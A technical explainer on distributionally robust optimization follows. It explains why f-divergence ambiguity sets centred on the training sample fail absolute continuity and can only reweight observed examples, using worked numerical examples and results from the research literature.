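# Replacing the data distribution by the training sample in robust objectives: the absolute continuity problem

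## What does a robust training objective ask for, and what is absolute continuity?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for choosing a model or other decision when the probability distribution it will face is uncertain. The modeller fixes a set of distributions, often all those within some distance of the one that produced the data, and minimises the worst expected loss over that set. Operations researchers developed the idea for problems such as ordering stock or picking a portfolio. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to train models that still work when the data distribution changes.

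In theory, the set contains distributions close to the data distribution. That distribution is unknown, so in practice we use the training sample instead. Ordinary training makes the same substitution, usually without much harm. But the substitution changes many robust objectives, because several common measures of closeness are infinite for any distribution that gives probability to a point outside the sample. Such distributions fail a condition called absolute continuity.

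### From average loss to worst-case loss

Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, describes the ordinary case, in which a task has an unknown distribution p over pairs of an input x and an output y, such as a film review and its sentiment. A loss ℓ_θ(x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one pair. The goal is to minimise the expected loss under p, written E_p[ℓ_θ]. Because p is unknown, this can't be computed, so training minimises the average loss over n training examples instead.

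The average training loss is the expectation E_p̂[ℓ_θ] under the empirical distribution p̂, which puts probability 1/n on each training example and none anywhere else. Ordinary training therefore replaces p with p̂. For a fixed model this is reasonable, because the average over a random sample approaches the true expectation as n grows. The replacement only requires the average losses under p̂ and p to agree, not the probabilities of individual points.

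A low average error can hide a high error on a small part of the data. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on tweets from Los Angeles, some in General American English and some with many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that training data often leave out. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected it in 25% of the General American tweets and 60% of the dialect-heavy ones. The reference labels for the dialect-heavy tweets came from only three annotators, all African American speakers of the dialect, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The dialect's rarity in training data is probably not the whole explanation. Annotators from outside the community reacted more strongly to profanity-based features of the dialect than speakers did, and if the training labels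 carry the same bias, reweighting the examples will not remove it.

The gap also appears in the reward models that score responses when language models are trained. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated a benchmark into African American Language and found that 17 reward models agreed with the benchmark's preferences 4 percentage points less often, on average, than on the original. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

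DRO replaces the single expectation with the largest one in a set Q:

min over θ of [ max over q ∈ Q of E_q[ℓ_θ] ]

Q is the ambiguity set, and the distribution q that attains the maximum is the adversary. This is a zero-sum game in which one player sets θ to make the loss small and the other sets q to make it large. If Q contains the distribution that the model is applied to after training, the inner maximum is an upper bound on the model's expected loss there. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that Q is difficult to choose because it has to be large enough to include the shifts of interest, but a set that is too large contains distributions on which no model could do well.

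Their experiments show that a classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on some groups. They trained one on about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam, and split the test data into groups by label and by English variety, using an automatic dialect detector. With ordinary training, accuracy was 81.56% on average and 19.57% on the worst-scoring group.

When the groups are known in advance, Q can be the list of groups. Work on language models still uses this version. For example, *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies training that minimises the worst expected loss over a predefined set of data sources. But often nobody has recorded which speaker or dialect an example came from, and Michel and colleagues call collecting such annotations "expensive and ethically fraught". The usual alternative is to let Q contain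 every distribution close enough to p, which requires a definition of "close".

### A four-outcome example

An example with four possible outcomes, numbered 0 to 3, is small enough to work through the definitions by hand. One fixed model has losses of 0, 1, 2 and 10 on these outcomes. Outcome 3 can stand for the rare dialect. The training sample has four draws, which are 0, 0, 1 and 2.

| Outcome | Loss | p | p̂ | A candidate q |
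|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Expected loss | | 1.65 | 0.75 | 2.60 |

The last column is one distribution that an adversary might use. It doubles the probability of the high-loss outcome and reduces the combined probability of outcomes 0 and 1 by the same amount.

This sample is typical. Four independent draws miss outcome 3 with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so roughly two samples in three do not contain it. Two 0s, one 1 and one 2 is the most likely result of four draws, with a probability of about 12%. Even so, the average loss on the sample is less than half the true average loss.

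### Support, absolute continuity and the density ratio

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its probability lies. The support of p is all four outcomes, while the support of p̂ is {0, 1, 2}. In general, the support of p̂ is the set of training examples.

A distribution q is absolutely continuous with respect to a distribution p, written q ≪ p, if every event with probability zero under p also has probability zero under q. The relation can hold in one direction and fail in the other. In the example, p̂ ≪ p holds because every outcome has positive probability under p, but p ≪ p̂ fails because outcome 3 has probability 0 under p̂ and 0.10 under p.

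With finitely many outcomes, q ≪ p means that the support of q lies inside the support of p. With continuous data, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, let p be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let q put all its probability on the point 0.5. That point is in the support of p, but p gives every single point probability zero, so q ≪ p fails. An empirical distribution p̂ also puts all its probability on single points, so if p has a smooth density, neither p̂ nor p is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

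When q ≪ p holds, the Radon–Nikodym theorem from measure theory guarantees a density ratio dq/dp, a function that gives the weight by which to multiply p at each point to obtain q. With finitely many outcomes, this weight is q(z)/p(z) wherever p(z) is positive. For the candidate q in the table, the weights are 0.89, 0.8, 1 and 2. The weights are never negative, and their average under p is exactly 1.

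The density ratio makes it possible to compute an expectation under q without ever sampling from q:

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(z) ℓ(z) = Σ p(z) · (q(z)/p(z)) · ℓ(z) = E_p[(dq/dp) ℓ]

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 × 2 + 0.10 × 2 × 10 = 2.6, which matches the table.

The middle step divides by p(z), so it needs p(z) > 0 wherever q(z) > 0. With p̂ as the reference, the weights on outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are all 0.8, but outcome 3 has no weight because 0.20/0 is undefined. The weighted average over the sample is 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 instead of the correct 2.6, because it omits outcome 3's contribution. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.8 under p̂ instead of 1, since they leave out the 0.20 probability that q puts on outcome 3.

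### Measuring closeness with f-divergences

An f-divergence turns the density ratio into a single number. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio at each point, and average under p:

D_f(q‖p) = E_p[ f(dq/dp) ]

If q equals p the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Otherwise it cannot be negative, because f is convex and the ratio averages to 1. Many papers write φ for f and speak of φ-divergences. The choice f(t) = (t − 1)² gives a chi-squared divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance. The most common choice is f(t) = t log t, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

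KL(q‖p) = E_p[(dq/dp) log(dq/dp)] = E_q[log(dq/dp)] if q ≪ p, and +∞ otherwise.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), includes the "otherwise" clause in the standard definition. Some other divergences, including total variation, can be used without absolute continuity, and the survey distinguishes ambiguity sets that add q ≪ p as a requirement from those that do not. The requirement matters even when p itself is the reference. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) proves that under certain divergences, including total variation, estimating the worst-case loss accurately can require arbitrarily many samples. Its analysis traces the difficulty for total variation to the absolute continuity requirement.

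KL is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. The difference is modest for the candidate q in the table, where KL(q‖p) is 0.047 and KL(p‖q) is 0.039 (with natural logarithms). For p and p̂, however, KL(p̂‖p) is 0.108 while KL(p‖p̂) is infinite. Kuhn and colleagues stress that the asymmetry produces two strictly different ambiguity sets around the same sample, depending on whether p̂ is the second argument, as in KL(q‖p̂), or the first, as in KL(p̂‖q). KL(p̂‖q) is also called the Burg-entropy divergence.

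### Putting the sample at the centre

Early DRO did not use divergences. Kuhn and colleagues trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Ambiguity sets like Scarf's contain every distribution with the specified moments. Very different distributions can have the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions that plentiful data would rule out. Researchers therefore turned to sets that contain every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution.

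Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues built such sets from f-divergences in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011, published in *Management Science* in 2013). They assumed a fixed, finite list of scenarios and centred the set on the scenarios' frequencies in the data. They chose the radius to make the set an approximate confidence region for the true probabilities, and showed that the resulting problem can be solved efficiently for most of the usual divergences.

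Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, dropped the finite list and allowed the reference distribution to be discrete or continuous. They use the density-ratio identity to turn the search for a worst distribution into a search for a worst weighting function L = dq/dp. They then maximise the reference average of L times the loss, subject to an upper limit on the reference average of L log L. This problem is convex because t log t is convex, and they solve it in closed form.

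Hu and Hong describe the reference as a best guess that may come from "statistical fitting". If that means a normal curve fitted to the data, the reference has positive density along the whole line, and an adversary can add probability to any region, including regions where the sample has no points. Machine-learning practice usually skips the fitting and uses p̂ directly. The result is the plug-in objective:

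min over θ of [ max over q with D(q‖p̂) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ_θ] ]

where ρ is the radius. A current example concerns direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes its robust version in exactly this form, with the preference data as p̂ and with D either a divergence or a transport distance, which measures how far probability has to move.

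If p̂ replaces p and closeness is measured by KL(q‖p̂), the candidate q that doubles the probability of outcome 3 is infinitely far from p̂, although it is only 0.047 away from p. The true distribution p is also infinitely far from p̂, so no finite radius brings either of them into the set. Every q that remains puts all its probability on the sample points, as *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) notes. Michel and colleagues met the same obstacle when their adversary was a neural language model, which gives some probability to sentences that no training set contains. In a footnote they remark that substituting p̂ for p "poses issues here", because their adversary is not absolutely continuous with respect to p̂. In an earlier footnote they list among KL's advantages that a finite value of KL(q‖p) keeps the adversary within the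 support of p. Once p̂ replaces p, the same property excludes every sentence outside the training data.

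## Why does the divergence become infinite when the sample replaces the population?

Some formulas use only draws from the data distribution p, as an average does, while others use the probability that p gives to a particular point (for continuous data, the density there). The training sample provides draws from p but not the probabilities p gives to new points, because p̂ is zero at all of them.

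### Drawing from p and looking up p

The expected loss E_p[ℓ_θ] needs only draws. The divergence KL(q‖p) needs more:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z)]

To compute E_q[log p(z)], we draw points z from the adversary q and look up log p(z) at each one. When the sample distribution p̂ replaces p, any z outside the sample has p̂(z) = 0, and log 0 is −∞. If q gives such points any probability, KL(q‖p̂) is +∞.

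With the arguments in the other order, the same substitution causes much less trouble:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(z)] − E_p[log q(z)]

The modeller can estimate −E_p[log q(z)] by drawing samples from p and evaluating q, which the modeller constructed. Replacing p with p̂ turns this term into the average negative log-likelihood of the training examples, which is the ordinary training loss of a language model. Computing E_p[log p(z)] requires p's density, but this term doesn't depend on q, so the modeller can drop it when fitting q.

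In any robust objective, the sample can replace p where the formula requires only draws from p, but not where it requires the value of p at points drawn from q.

| Expression | What it needs from p | Can p̂ replace p? |
|---|---|---|
| E_p[ℓ_θ], the expected loss | Draws | Yes |
| −E_p[log q], the log-loss of a model q | Draws | Yes |
| E_q[log p], part of KL(q‖p) | Density at points drawn from q | No |
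| E_p[(q/p) ℓ_θ], the reweighted loss | Draws, and the density inside the ratio | Only if q stays on the sample |

Rewriting the divergence as an average under p, KL(q‖p) = E_p[(q/p) log(q/p)], doesn't make it possible to estimate it from the sample alone, because the ratio still contains p's density. In the four-outcome example, the candidate q = (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) has a ratio to p̂ of 0.8 at every sample point. Averaging over the sample gives 0.8 × log 0.8 = −0.179, although a KL divergence is never negative. The average again omits outcome 3, so a program that computes the divergence this way returns a finite number where the correct value is infinite, with no error message.

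Michel and colleagues use a formula of this kind to estimate how far their adversary has moved from p. They average the ratio over held-out data, since the average needs only draws. They compute the ratio from two language models, the adversary and a model fitted to the training data. They use the fitted model because p̂ cannot supply the density.

### Continuous data, text and finite lists of outcomes

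How serious the problem is depends on the kind of data, and with continuous data it persists however large the sample is. If p has a density, p̂ and p are mutually singular, which means that some event (here, drawing one of the n training points) has probability one under p̂ and zero under p. p̂ is also mutually singular with any other distribution that has a density. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) contrasts this with the Wasserstein distance between p̂ and p, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

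Swapping the arguments doesn't help for continuous data. KL(p̂‖q) is also infinite when q has a density, because the training points have probability zero under q. Fitting a density by maximum likelihood still works because it uses only the average of log q over the sample and drops the term that makes KL(p̂‖q) infinite.

Text is different because its outcomes are countable, so a single sentence can have positive probability. A standard language model gives some probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every finite string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. KL(q‖p̂) is therefore infinite whenever q is such a model. KL(p̂‖q) is finite, because the model gives every training sentence positive probability. If the n training sentences are all different, KL(p̂‖q) equals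 their average negative log-likelihood minus log n.

When the list of possible outcomes is finite, the problem becomes less likely as the sample grows. Outcome 3 in the example has probability 0.10, so n draws miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 44. Once every possible outcome has appeared, KL(q‖p̂) is finite for every q on the list. Ben-Tal and colleagues' fixed list of scenarios is an example of such a finite list.

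The chance of missing an outcome falls more slowly with sample size when the outcome is rare. For an outcome with probability 0.001, it drops below 1% only at n = 4,603. Sorting continuous data into a finite number of bins is also common, and every empty bin then has the same effect as the missing outcome 3.

A finite list also makes it possible to bound the distance between p̂ and p. Liu and colleagues cite a version of Sanov's theorem, a standard result on how improbable an unrepresentative sample is:

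Prob[KL(p̂‖p) > r] ≤ (n + 1)^m · e^(−rn)

where m is the number of possible outcomes. The bound is loose for small samples. With m = 4 and r = 0.108, the value of KL(p̂‖p) in the example, it only falls below 1 when n is close to 200. For continuous data, as Liu and colleagues point out, no such bound exists.

### The general formula for an f-divergence

The earlier definition of an f-divergence, the average of f(dq/dp̂), covers only adversaries that stay on the sample. The general definition uses the Lebesgue decomposition theorem, which splits q into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to p̂ and a part that is singular to it. For an empirical distribution this split is simple. The absolutely continuous part, q_a, is whatever probability q puts on the training examples, and the singular part is the rest. The divergence is then

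D_f(q‖p̂) = E_p̂[ f(dq_a/dp̂) ] + f^∞ · q(outside the sample), where f^∞ = lim f(t)/t as t → ∞.

If q puts nothing outside the sample, the last term counts as zero, even when f^∞ is infinite. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) calls f^∞ the "maximal slope" of f, because the slope of the convex function f approaches this value as t grows. Each unit of probability that q puts outside the sample adds f^∞ to the divergence.

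*Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (Butucea, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) explains f^∞ with a limiting argument that goes back to Imre Csiszár's 1964 work. Suppose p̂ gave a missing point a tiny probability ε instead of zero. If q gives the point probability a, the point contributes ε · f(a/ε) to the divergence. With u = a/ε, this equals a · f(u)/u, which tends to a · f^∞ as ε tends to zero.

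For the candidate q, a is 0.20. With f(t) = t log t, outcome 3 contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/ε), which is 0.60 at ε = 0.01 and 2.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶. This contribution grows slowly but without limit as ε approaches 0. For the chi-squared divergence, it grows much faster, from 3.6 to about 40,000 over the same range of ε. For total variation, it approaches 0.10.

Butucea and colleagues add that without the f^∞ term the divergence could be negative, as the value of −0.179 above illustrates.

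A finer split also shows the role of f(0). *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) separates the divergence into an integral over the region where both distributions are positive and two terms for the regions where only one of them is. Applied to p̂, this gives

D_f(q‖p̂) = (average of f over training examples that q keeps) + f(0) · p̂(examples that q drops) + f^∞ · q(outside the sample)

So f(0) is the amount added per unit of sample probability on examples where q is zero. The table lists both constants for common divergences. Its last column gives the distance between the true distribution p = (0.45, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10) and the sample p̂ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0).

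| Divergence | f(t) | f(0) | f^∞ | f(0) + f^∞ | Value for q = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p̂) | t log t | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| KL(p̂‖q), Burg entropy | −log t | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0.108 |
| Chi-squared, sample second (Pearson) | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Chi-squared, sample first (Neyman) | (t − 1)²/t | ∞ | 1 | ∞ | 0.118 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.104 |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0.100 |

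The distribution that produced the sample is infinitely far from it under KL(q‖p̂) and Pearson's chi-squared, but fairly close under the other four measures.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, if f^∞ is infinite, every distribution at a finite divergence from p̂ puts all its probability on the training examples. If f(0) is infinite, every such distribution gives positive probability to every training example. Only f(0) is infinite for KL(p̂‖q), so a ball defined by this divergence lets the adversary add new outcomes but not reduce a training example's probability to zero.

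The constants f(0) and f^∞ depend on how one writes f. Adding c(t − 1) to f lowers f(0) by c and raises f^∞ by c, but leaves the divergence unchanged because the density ratio averages to 1 once off-sample probability is included. The divergence therefore determines only the sum f(0) + f^∞ and whether each constant is finite. Kuhn and colleagues write the Burg-entropy function as −log t + t − 1 and so report f^∞ = 1, where the table has 0. Even with f^∞ = 0, moving probability off the sample increases the divergence through the average over the training examples, each of which now has less probability.

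The Cressie–Read family, for example, moves gradually between these cases as its parameter β increases. For β between 0 and 1, Kuhn and colleagues give f^∞ = 1/(1 − β), which is 2 at β = 0.5 (a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance), 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. KL(q‖p̂) is the limit as β approaches 1, and f^∞ is infinite for β ≥ 1.

A finite f^∞ makes no difference if the ambiguity set also requires q ≪ p̂, because the adversary can then put probability only on the sample points.

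### All continuous distributions or none

If q has a density, it assigns zero probability to the set of training examples. The divergence is then f(0) + f^∞, whatever the shape of q. *On the capacity of deep generative networks for approximating distributions* (2021) proves this in a few lines from the Lebesgue decomposition, and Butucea and colleagues show that this is the largest value the divergence can take.

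It follows that every continuous distribution is equally far from p̂, so a normal curve fitted to the data is no closer than a uniform distribution on a distant interval. Liu and colleagues conclude that an ambiguity set defined as a ball around p̂ contains no continuous distribution until its radius reaches f(0) + f^∞, at which point it contains every distribution. This radius is 1 for total variation, 2 for squared Hellinger, and infinite for both orders of KL and both versions of chi-squared.

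If the true p is continuous, the ball has zero coverage unless it includes every distribution, and then the worst case is the largest possible loss. Collecting more data doesn't raise the coverage, and neither does enlarging the radius short of that point.

A ball below the threshold can still contain distributions that are partly continuous. Suppose the adversary scales down every training example by a factor 1 − δ and spreads the remaining probability δ anywhere outside the sample. Its divergence from p̂ is

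f(1 − δ) + δ · f^∞

Because f is convex, scaling the probability of every example by the same factor frees that much probability with the least divergence. For total variation, this divergence equals δ, so an adversary restricted to a ball of radius 0.2 can put up to 20% of its probability anywhere. For KL(q‖p̂), it is infinite for every δ above zero.

### How far KL(p̂‖q) lets the adversary leave the sample

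For KL(p̂‖q), the expression f(1 − δ) + δ · f^∞ is −log(1 − δ). Setting this equal to the radius r gives the largest probability that the adversary can put outside the sample:

δ = 1 − e^(−r)

The ball allows outcomes missing from the sample a total probability of at most 9.5% at r = 0.1, 39% at r = 0.5 and 63% at r = 1. In the four-outcome example, the smallest ball that contains p has r = 0.108 and allows 10.3%, slightly more than the 10% that p gives to outcome 3. The worst-case expected loss over this ball is 1.74, close to the true expected loss of 1.65, while the average loss on the sample was 0.75.

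The formula doesn't depend on which new outcome receives the probability. If outcome 3 had a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the adversary could still give it a probability of 10.3%, and the worst-case expected loss would exceed 103. If losses have no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for every positive r.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, consider this a worse defect than the exclusion of new outcomes. They note that when f^∞ is finite and the losses are all different, the worst-case distribution adds at most one new outcome, the unobserved one with the highest loss. They tested this on a stock-ordering problem with demand between 0 and 100 units, samples of 50 and 500, and a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with at least 95% probability. When demand followed a binomial distribution centred on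 50, the worst case under KL(p̂‖q) had a large spike at exactly 100, a value whose true probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The spike was larger for the smaller sample. Its position depends on the modeller's upper limit for demand, which may be arbitrary. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the resulting orders are too cautious, although they compared worst-case distributions, not what the orders would cost in practice.

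However, it makes statistical sense to allow some probability off the sample, because an outcome of probability δ fails to appear in n draws with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, so a small sample can't rule it out. KL(p̂‖q) measures how much less likely the sample is under q than under p̂. Kuhn and colleagues explain that with discrete data, a ball defined by this divergence contains the distributions that give the observed sample at least a certain likelihood. In the example, the sample is 0.648 times as likely under p as under p̂, and 0.648 is e^(−4 × 0.108). Four draws are consistent with a 10% chance of an unseen outcome. The draws don't show how bad that outcome would be, so the modeller has to supply the list of possible outcomes.

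For text, the radius needed to include realistic distributions can be very large. Suppose that 100,000 different training sentences have an average negative log-likelihood of 60 under the true distribution. Since log 100,000 is about 11.5, KL(p̂‖p) is about 48.5. Although this divergence is finite, a ball that contains p also contains distributions that put all but e^(−48.5) of their probability on a single unseen sentence, so the constraint hardly limits the adversary.

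### What goes wrong in practice

This problem also affects methods that combine two sources of information by requiring the adversary to be close to both. Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, want to intersect two balls around different estimates of an outcome's distribution. One estimate reweights past outcomes, and the other adds past prediction errors to a new prediction, so the two generally put probability on different points. They reject f-divergences because the intersection "is always empty unless the two reference measures have the same support".

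That is true of their estimates under KL(q‖p̂), but not in general. If two samples have no points in common, no distribution can put all its probability on points in both, so the balls don't meet at any finite radius. If the samples share even one point, the balls can meet at the distribution that puts all its probability on that point. For example, if the samples are {0, 1} and {1, 2}, the distribution that always gives 1 has a KL divergence of log 2 = 0.693 from each. Under KL(p̂‖q), the balls can meet even when the samples have no points in common, because an equal mixture of the two is also at a divergence of 0.693 from each.

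The problem is worse when the adversary is a generative model. Suppose that a language model q_ψ with parameters ψ must satisfy KL(q_ψ‖p̂) ≤ κ. The divergence is infinite for every ψ, so no ψ satisfies the constraint, however large κ is, and the inner maximum is over an empty set. Michel and colleagues discard any adversary whose estimated divergence from p exceeds log 10, about 2.3. If they had measured the divergence from p̂ correctly, they would have discarded every adversary, including the model they started from.

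Replacing the constraint with a penalty doesn't help. The adversary would then maximise

E_{q_ψ}[ℓ_θ] − τ · KL(q_ψ‖p̂)

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. As long as the expected loss is finite, this objective is −∞ for every ψ. No adversary scores better than any other, and there is no gradient to follow. An adversary that consists only of n weights, one for each training example, avoids the problem because it never leaves the sample, but it can't represent any example that the sample lacks.

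## What is lost if the adversary may only reweight the training examples?

Many DRO methods in machine learning keep the plug-in objective with KL(q‖p̂) or Pearson's chi-squared and let the adversary choose only the training examples' weights q₁, …, q_n, which add up to 1.

### The worst-case weights

Write ℓ_i for the model's loss on training example i. Under KL(q‖p̂), the adversary's problem is to

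maximise Σ q_i ℓ_i subject to Σ q_i log(n q_i) ≤ ρ and Σ q_i = 1.

To solve it, give the divergence limit a multiplier λ > 0 and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 a multiplier μ. Then set the derivative with respect to q_i to zero:

ℓ_i − λ(log(n q_i) + 1) − μ = 0

This makes q_i proportional to e^(ℓ_i/λ), and since the weights add up to 1,

q_i = e^(ℓ_i/λ) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j/λ)

A small radius gives a large λ and nearly equal weights. As the radius grows, λ falls and the weight concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. For the sample {0, 0, 1, 2} and λ = 1, each 0 gets a weight of 0.08, the 1 gets 0.22 and the 2 gets 0.61. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same exponential weights for a language model's preference data.

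Putting the weights back into the objective gives a formula with only one unknown, which Kuhn and colleagues prove for general reference distributions:

worst case = min over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ log( (1/n) Σ e^(ℓ_i/λ) ) ]

For Pearson's chi-squared, the weights rise linearly with the loss instead of exponentially. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016, published in 2018) gives a formula for the worst case with groups of examples. With one example per group, the worst case equals the average training loss plus √(ρV), where V is the variance of the training losses, as long as the radius ρ is small enough that no weight becomes negative.

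Whatever the divergence, a weighted average of training losses can't exceed the largest training loss. Under KL, the adversary reaches this cap at radius ρ = log n if a single example has the largest loss, and increasing the radius further doesn't change the worst case. The table compares the worst case around p with the worst case around p̂ in the four-outcome example.

| Radius ρ | Worst case around p | Worst case around p̂ |
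|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 3.14 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 5.35 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 7.15 | 1.88 |
| log 10 = 2.303 | 10 | 2 |

At a radius of log 10, the adversary around p can put all its probability on outcome 3, because the divergence of that distribution from p is log(1/0.10). The worst the adversary around p̂ can do is put all its probability on outcome 2, which has a loss of 2, and it can already do that at a radius of log 4 = 1.386. At any radius below 0.583, the plug-in worst case is less than 1.65, the model's expected loss under p, so a modeller who treats it as a cautious upper bound understates even the true average loss.

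### Rare events that no sample contains

Restricting the adversary to reweighting matters most when rare events cause the harm. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, study networks such as power grids, where each component either works or fails. A network with 30 such components has 2³⁰ possible states, more than a billion. Historical records contain very few of these states, and an adversary that only reweights the records gives every other state a probability of zero.

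One example from Subramanyam and colleagues has three nodes that can fail, and so eight states. The planner chooses how much capacity to build on each link and incurs a penalty of 1,000 for each unit of unmet demand. Minimising the average cost over the sample took at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the lowest possible expected cost. If a sample contains no failures, p̂ puts all its probability on the state in which everything works. The only distribution at a finite KL(q‖p̂) is then p̂ itself, so the robust plan is the same as the non-robust one at any radius. Subramanyam and colleagues say that φ-divergence sets in general prevent the adversary from adding states missing from the sample, but a ball defined by KL(p̂‖q) allows it.

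### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Reweighting can also fail when the sample contains every kind of example that matters. Many neural networks have more parameters than training examples (they are overparameterised) and can bring the training loss close to zero on every example. If every training loss is zero, every weighted average of them is also zero, so the adversary cannot raise the loss by changing the weights.

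Suppose a second model in the four-outcome example has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 10. Its plug-in worst case is 0 at every radius, although its expected loss under p is 1 and its worst case around p at radius log 10 is still 10. A similar problem arises when the average loss on the training examples is small but not zero. If losses are never negative and average ε, an adversary that multiplies no example's weight by more than w can raise the average to at most wε.

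*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with group DRO, in which the adversary puts weights on known groups. In its Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier can therefore do well on average by using the background. CelebA has a similar correlation between hair colour and gender, and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has one between negation words and contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, first for training to convergence with standard settings, then for early stopping, where training ends before the model fits the data perfectly.

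| Dataset | Ordinary, to convergence | Group DRO, to convergence | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

At convergence, ordinary training and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI but helped on Waterbirds, although the paper's discussion describes the two methods as performing alike. With early stopping, group DRO did much better on all three datasets. Part of this gap is due to ordinary training getting worse, so the fairest comparison is between each method's best result. Group DRO's best result is still higher by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

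The other way to prevent a perfect fit is regularisation, usually an ℓ2 penalty on large parameters. With a penalty thousands of times stronger than the default, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, but the stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

### Why different weights can lead to the same model

An overparameterised network can reach zero training loss in many ways, so the example weights could in principle influence which solution training finds. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions they don't. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) The result covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training, including those of DRO methods that take p̂ as the reference.

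The argument is simplest for a linear model that predicts θ·x and uses squared loss. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters as follows, where η is the step size:

θ ← θ − η Σ q_i (θ·x_i − y_i) x_i

Every step adds some linear combination of the training inputs x₁, …, x_n to θ. The weights affect how much of each input is added, but not which combinations are possible. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one parameter vector reachable from a given starting point fits all n labels. Any weighting scheme that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same vector as ordinary training.

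Zhai and colleagues guarantee that the error goes to zero by assuming a small step size and weights that converge to positive values. The exponential weights converge this way if λ is fixed, because they all approach 1/n as the losses vanish. If the radius is fixed instead, λ shrinks with the losses and the weights can stay unequal.

The same conclusion holds approximately for very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. At any test input, the difference between the predictions of a network trained on reweighted examples and one trained on unweighted examples shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

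Classification needs a different argument because the logistic loss never reaches zero and the parameters grow without limit. For linear classifiers on separable data, the direction of the parameters, which determines the boundary, approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reason why weights don't change this. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

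Reweighting also makes little difference when the penalty is weak. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if a penalised, reweighted model has a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unpenalised ordinary model by at most a multiple of √ε. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits. With no penalty or a small one, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters as each other. They reached different parameters only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the training loss above zero.

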